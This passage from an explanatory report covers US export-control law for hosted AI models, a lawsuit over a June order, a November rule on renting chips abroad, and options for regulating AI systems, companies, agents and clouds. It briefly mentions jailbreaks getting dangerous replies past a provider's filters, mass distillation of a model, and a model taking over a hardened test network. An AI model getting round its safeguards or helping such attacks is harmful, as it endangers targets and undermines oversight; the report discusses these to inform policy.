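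This argument is good but limited. The object-code exception covers people inside the United States. Sending object code out of the country is still an export of software, so the comparison applies better to a Canadian using the model in Ohio than to one using it in Toronto. If Anthropic is right about Alibaba, distillation has also happened in practice. But Alibaba's campaign took millions of exchanges, so an ordinary customer does not come close to copying the model. Anthropic's evidence would support a limit on bulk collection or a ban on particular companies, and neither requires treating one reply as a transfer of the model.

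As an alternative, Rozenshtein suggests that the replies themselves might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This would avoid the question of whether the model was released, because the user plainly receives the reply. The approach works best when the answer is dangerous. A working attack on a bank's software might qualify, but a summary of a contract would not.

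The June order covered the models, not particular replies. To defend a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block dangerous replies. The legal question would then depend on a technical one about jailbreaks, on which the two sides disagreed.

The government's case is strongest for people who handle the weights. A foreign researcher at Anthropic with direct access to the weights has the technology itself, and *Harvard Law Review* accepts that this access is probably a release. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the people who would fix the jailbreak.

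Another, blunter argument for controlling access is that someone who uses a program on a remote server uses it just as if it were on their own computer. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* made this objection to the 2014 opinion. Hosted AI can offer more than a local copy would, since the service may supply tools and computing power that the user could never assemble. Where the weights are stored therefore matters little to anyone worried about what a foreign intelligence agency can do with Mythos.

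That is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't justify reading "release" as if it already meant "use". The two differ because a provider can cut off access to a service but can't take back a file it has released. The better reading of the current wording is that an ordinary reply is not an export of the model, although some replies might be exports of technology.

Other laws don't help the government much. US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, but the emergency-powers statute that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's replies.

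### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order. It argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind most of these controls, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

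Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether access is an export, and Commerce could send another company a similar letter.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would settle part of the question by letting BIS control foreigners' remote access to items covered by the export rules. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have this power yet. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. Even if the bill became law, someone would still have to decide whether a hosted model is a controlled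 item.

Foreign developers used the shutdown to promote their own models. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 and advertised it as one that any business could download and use across borders, according to Lawfare. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free from "the risk of export controls". Z.ai must have started building GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order affected the model's marketing more than its development.

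### Renting chips abroad

Since 2023 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement applies wherever these companies operate. It was less clear whether these companies could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia.

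Under the interim rule of November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to the restricted companies. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting round the existing controls, and states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

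The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, combines how many operations a chip does per second with the length of the numbers it works on, and the aggregate adds up all the chips. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}.$$

WilmerHale calls this threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. It is low for training a leading model but high enough to run one. The newer GB300 has a TPP of roughly 60,000, so a restricted company could rent nearly 200 of them at one site without exceeding the threshold. That would be enough for three of the 64-chip setups recommended for Kimi K3, and for many attempts at hacking a network.

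The rule binds anyone who owns or is responsible for the hardware, including a foreign data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt from this part of the rule. Separate data centres count as one if they share workloads as a single system. An operator that already supplies "significant" computing power to restricted companies has 90 days after the rule takes effect to get a licence. The main exception is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as the one behind an online shop's suggestions.

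A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from that requirement if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports.

BIS may not have the authority for all of this. Under the 2009 opinion, the export rules do not cover the service of providing computing power, and BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. In the interim rule, BIS avoids the problem by treating a change of use as a new transfer. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a restricted company, that legally counts as a transfer of the chips, even though nobody has moved them.

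That is a stretch, but less of one than the June order, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers in June. The chips did leave the United States, and export law has long put conditions on what buyers do with American goods.

Access to chips and access to a model give customers very different things, but the two are easy to confuse because customers get both over the internet and pay by use.

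| | Renting chips | Prompting a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | Computing power for their own programs and weights | Replies from weights that someone else controls |
| What the host can usually see | How much computing the customer uses | The prompts and the replies |
| Who sets the safeguards | The customer | The provider |
| What a hostile customer could do | Train a model, or run a stolen or open-weight one without filters | Get help within the filters, or collect replies for distillation |
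| US export control in late 2026 | The November interim rule, once in force | None specific to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 after 30 June |

WilmerHale warns that the November rule may apply when a data centre rents chips to a permitted customer who then trains or provides AI models for a restricted company. A company in Singapore that hosts open-weight models might therefore need to know who its customers' customers are, even though the models are free to download.

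### Regulating systems, companies, agents or clouds

If training runs and weights are incomplete targets, regulators could add duties for other people. Goemans and colleagues compare four options.

| Target | What the rules would cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | A product much more capable than the model inside it, such as a third party's hacking agent | Finding the few that matter among a huge number of products |
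| Companies | Internal safety reviews, reporting channels, perhaps registration or a licence to operate | Favouring established firms and encouraging box-ticking |
| Agents | What an agent may reach, how others can identify it, and how agents deal with each other | Tests of one model can't show how many will interact |
| Cloud providers | Who rents computing power or runs models, and signs of misuse | Privacy, cost and customers' confidentiality |

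Rules for systems would fill the most obvious gap in the state laws. If a company's scaffold makes an ordinary model excellent at hacking, that company knows more about the product than the model's developer does and could test it before selling it. But most AI products add nothing dangerous, and making a language-learning app follow the same rules would be wasteful. Existing law on faulty products, consumer protection and personal data already covers many of the companies that sell them.

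Rules for companies are probably the easiest to add, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act already use revenue to identify large developers. Such rules could require a firm to review a model again before offering much longer runs or a new scaffold. They don't help much when responsibility is spread across many people, as it is when strangers retrain and share an open-weight model.

For agents, Goemans and colleagues propose limits on access, unique identifiers, and standard ways for agents to communicate. An identifier would let a website's owner see which agent had attacked the site and complain to the right person. This works only if the agent carries an identifier, so it would help more with accidents than with crime.

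Cloud rules could do the most to control inference gain, since someone has to supply the computing, but they also raise the hardest objections. The first option is to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Critics have argued that this conflicts with privacy law. The November rule creates a similar check for chips anyway. If a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know about a violation, so a cautious exporter will demand the names of the centre's customers.

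A second option is to scan customers' activity. A provider that hosts a model can do this automatically and keep logs only when a precise detector finds signs of something like pathogen development. Scanning is much harder when a customer rents bare hardware, because the host normally can't see inside the customer's programs. Technical methods may eventually allow some checks without exposing the data, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring at this scale would be legally or commercially viable.

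The third is to look for unusual amounts of computing. This protects privacy better because the host only has to measure how much computing customers use. But the median run in which GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network cost $168, which wouldn't stand out on many companies' bills.

Goemans and colleagues think these methods work best together. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10 of a cloud company's million customers are planning an attack. A content detector flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else, so nine of the roughly 10,000 flagged accounts belong to attackers. A second detector, which looks for spikes in computing use, flags half the attackers and 2% of the rest. If the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, both flag about 205 accounts, and four or five of those belong to attackers.

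A team could investigate 205 accounts but not 10,000. But requiring both signals misses half the attackers that the content detector caught. The two signals' false alarms are probably correlated too, since a legitimate security firm may both ask about exploits and run agents all night. Checking customers' identities would help to clear such firms, but it raises the privacy objection again.

Critics could fairly call all this premature, and a patchwork of half-tested rules might waste effort better spent on the leading developers. Goemans and colleagues concede that some of the obstacles may be insurmountable. They want researchers to work out which rules are feasible before it becomes clear that testing models at release has failed. That is a sensible research programme, but it does not yet justify making every cloud company read its customers' files.

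None of these rules would reach someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines. In that case, Goemans and colleagues suggest protecting the things an attacker would need next. US policy already requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, and a supplier can refuse a dangerous order regardless of which model the customer used to plan it.
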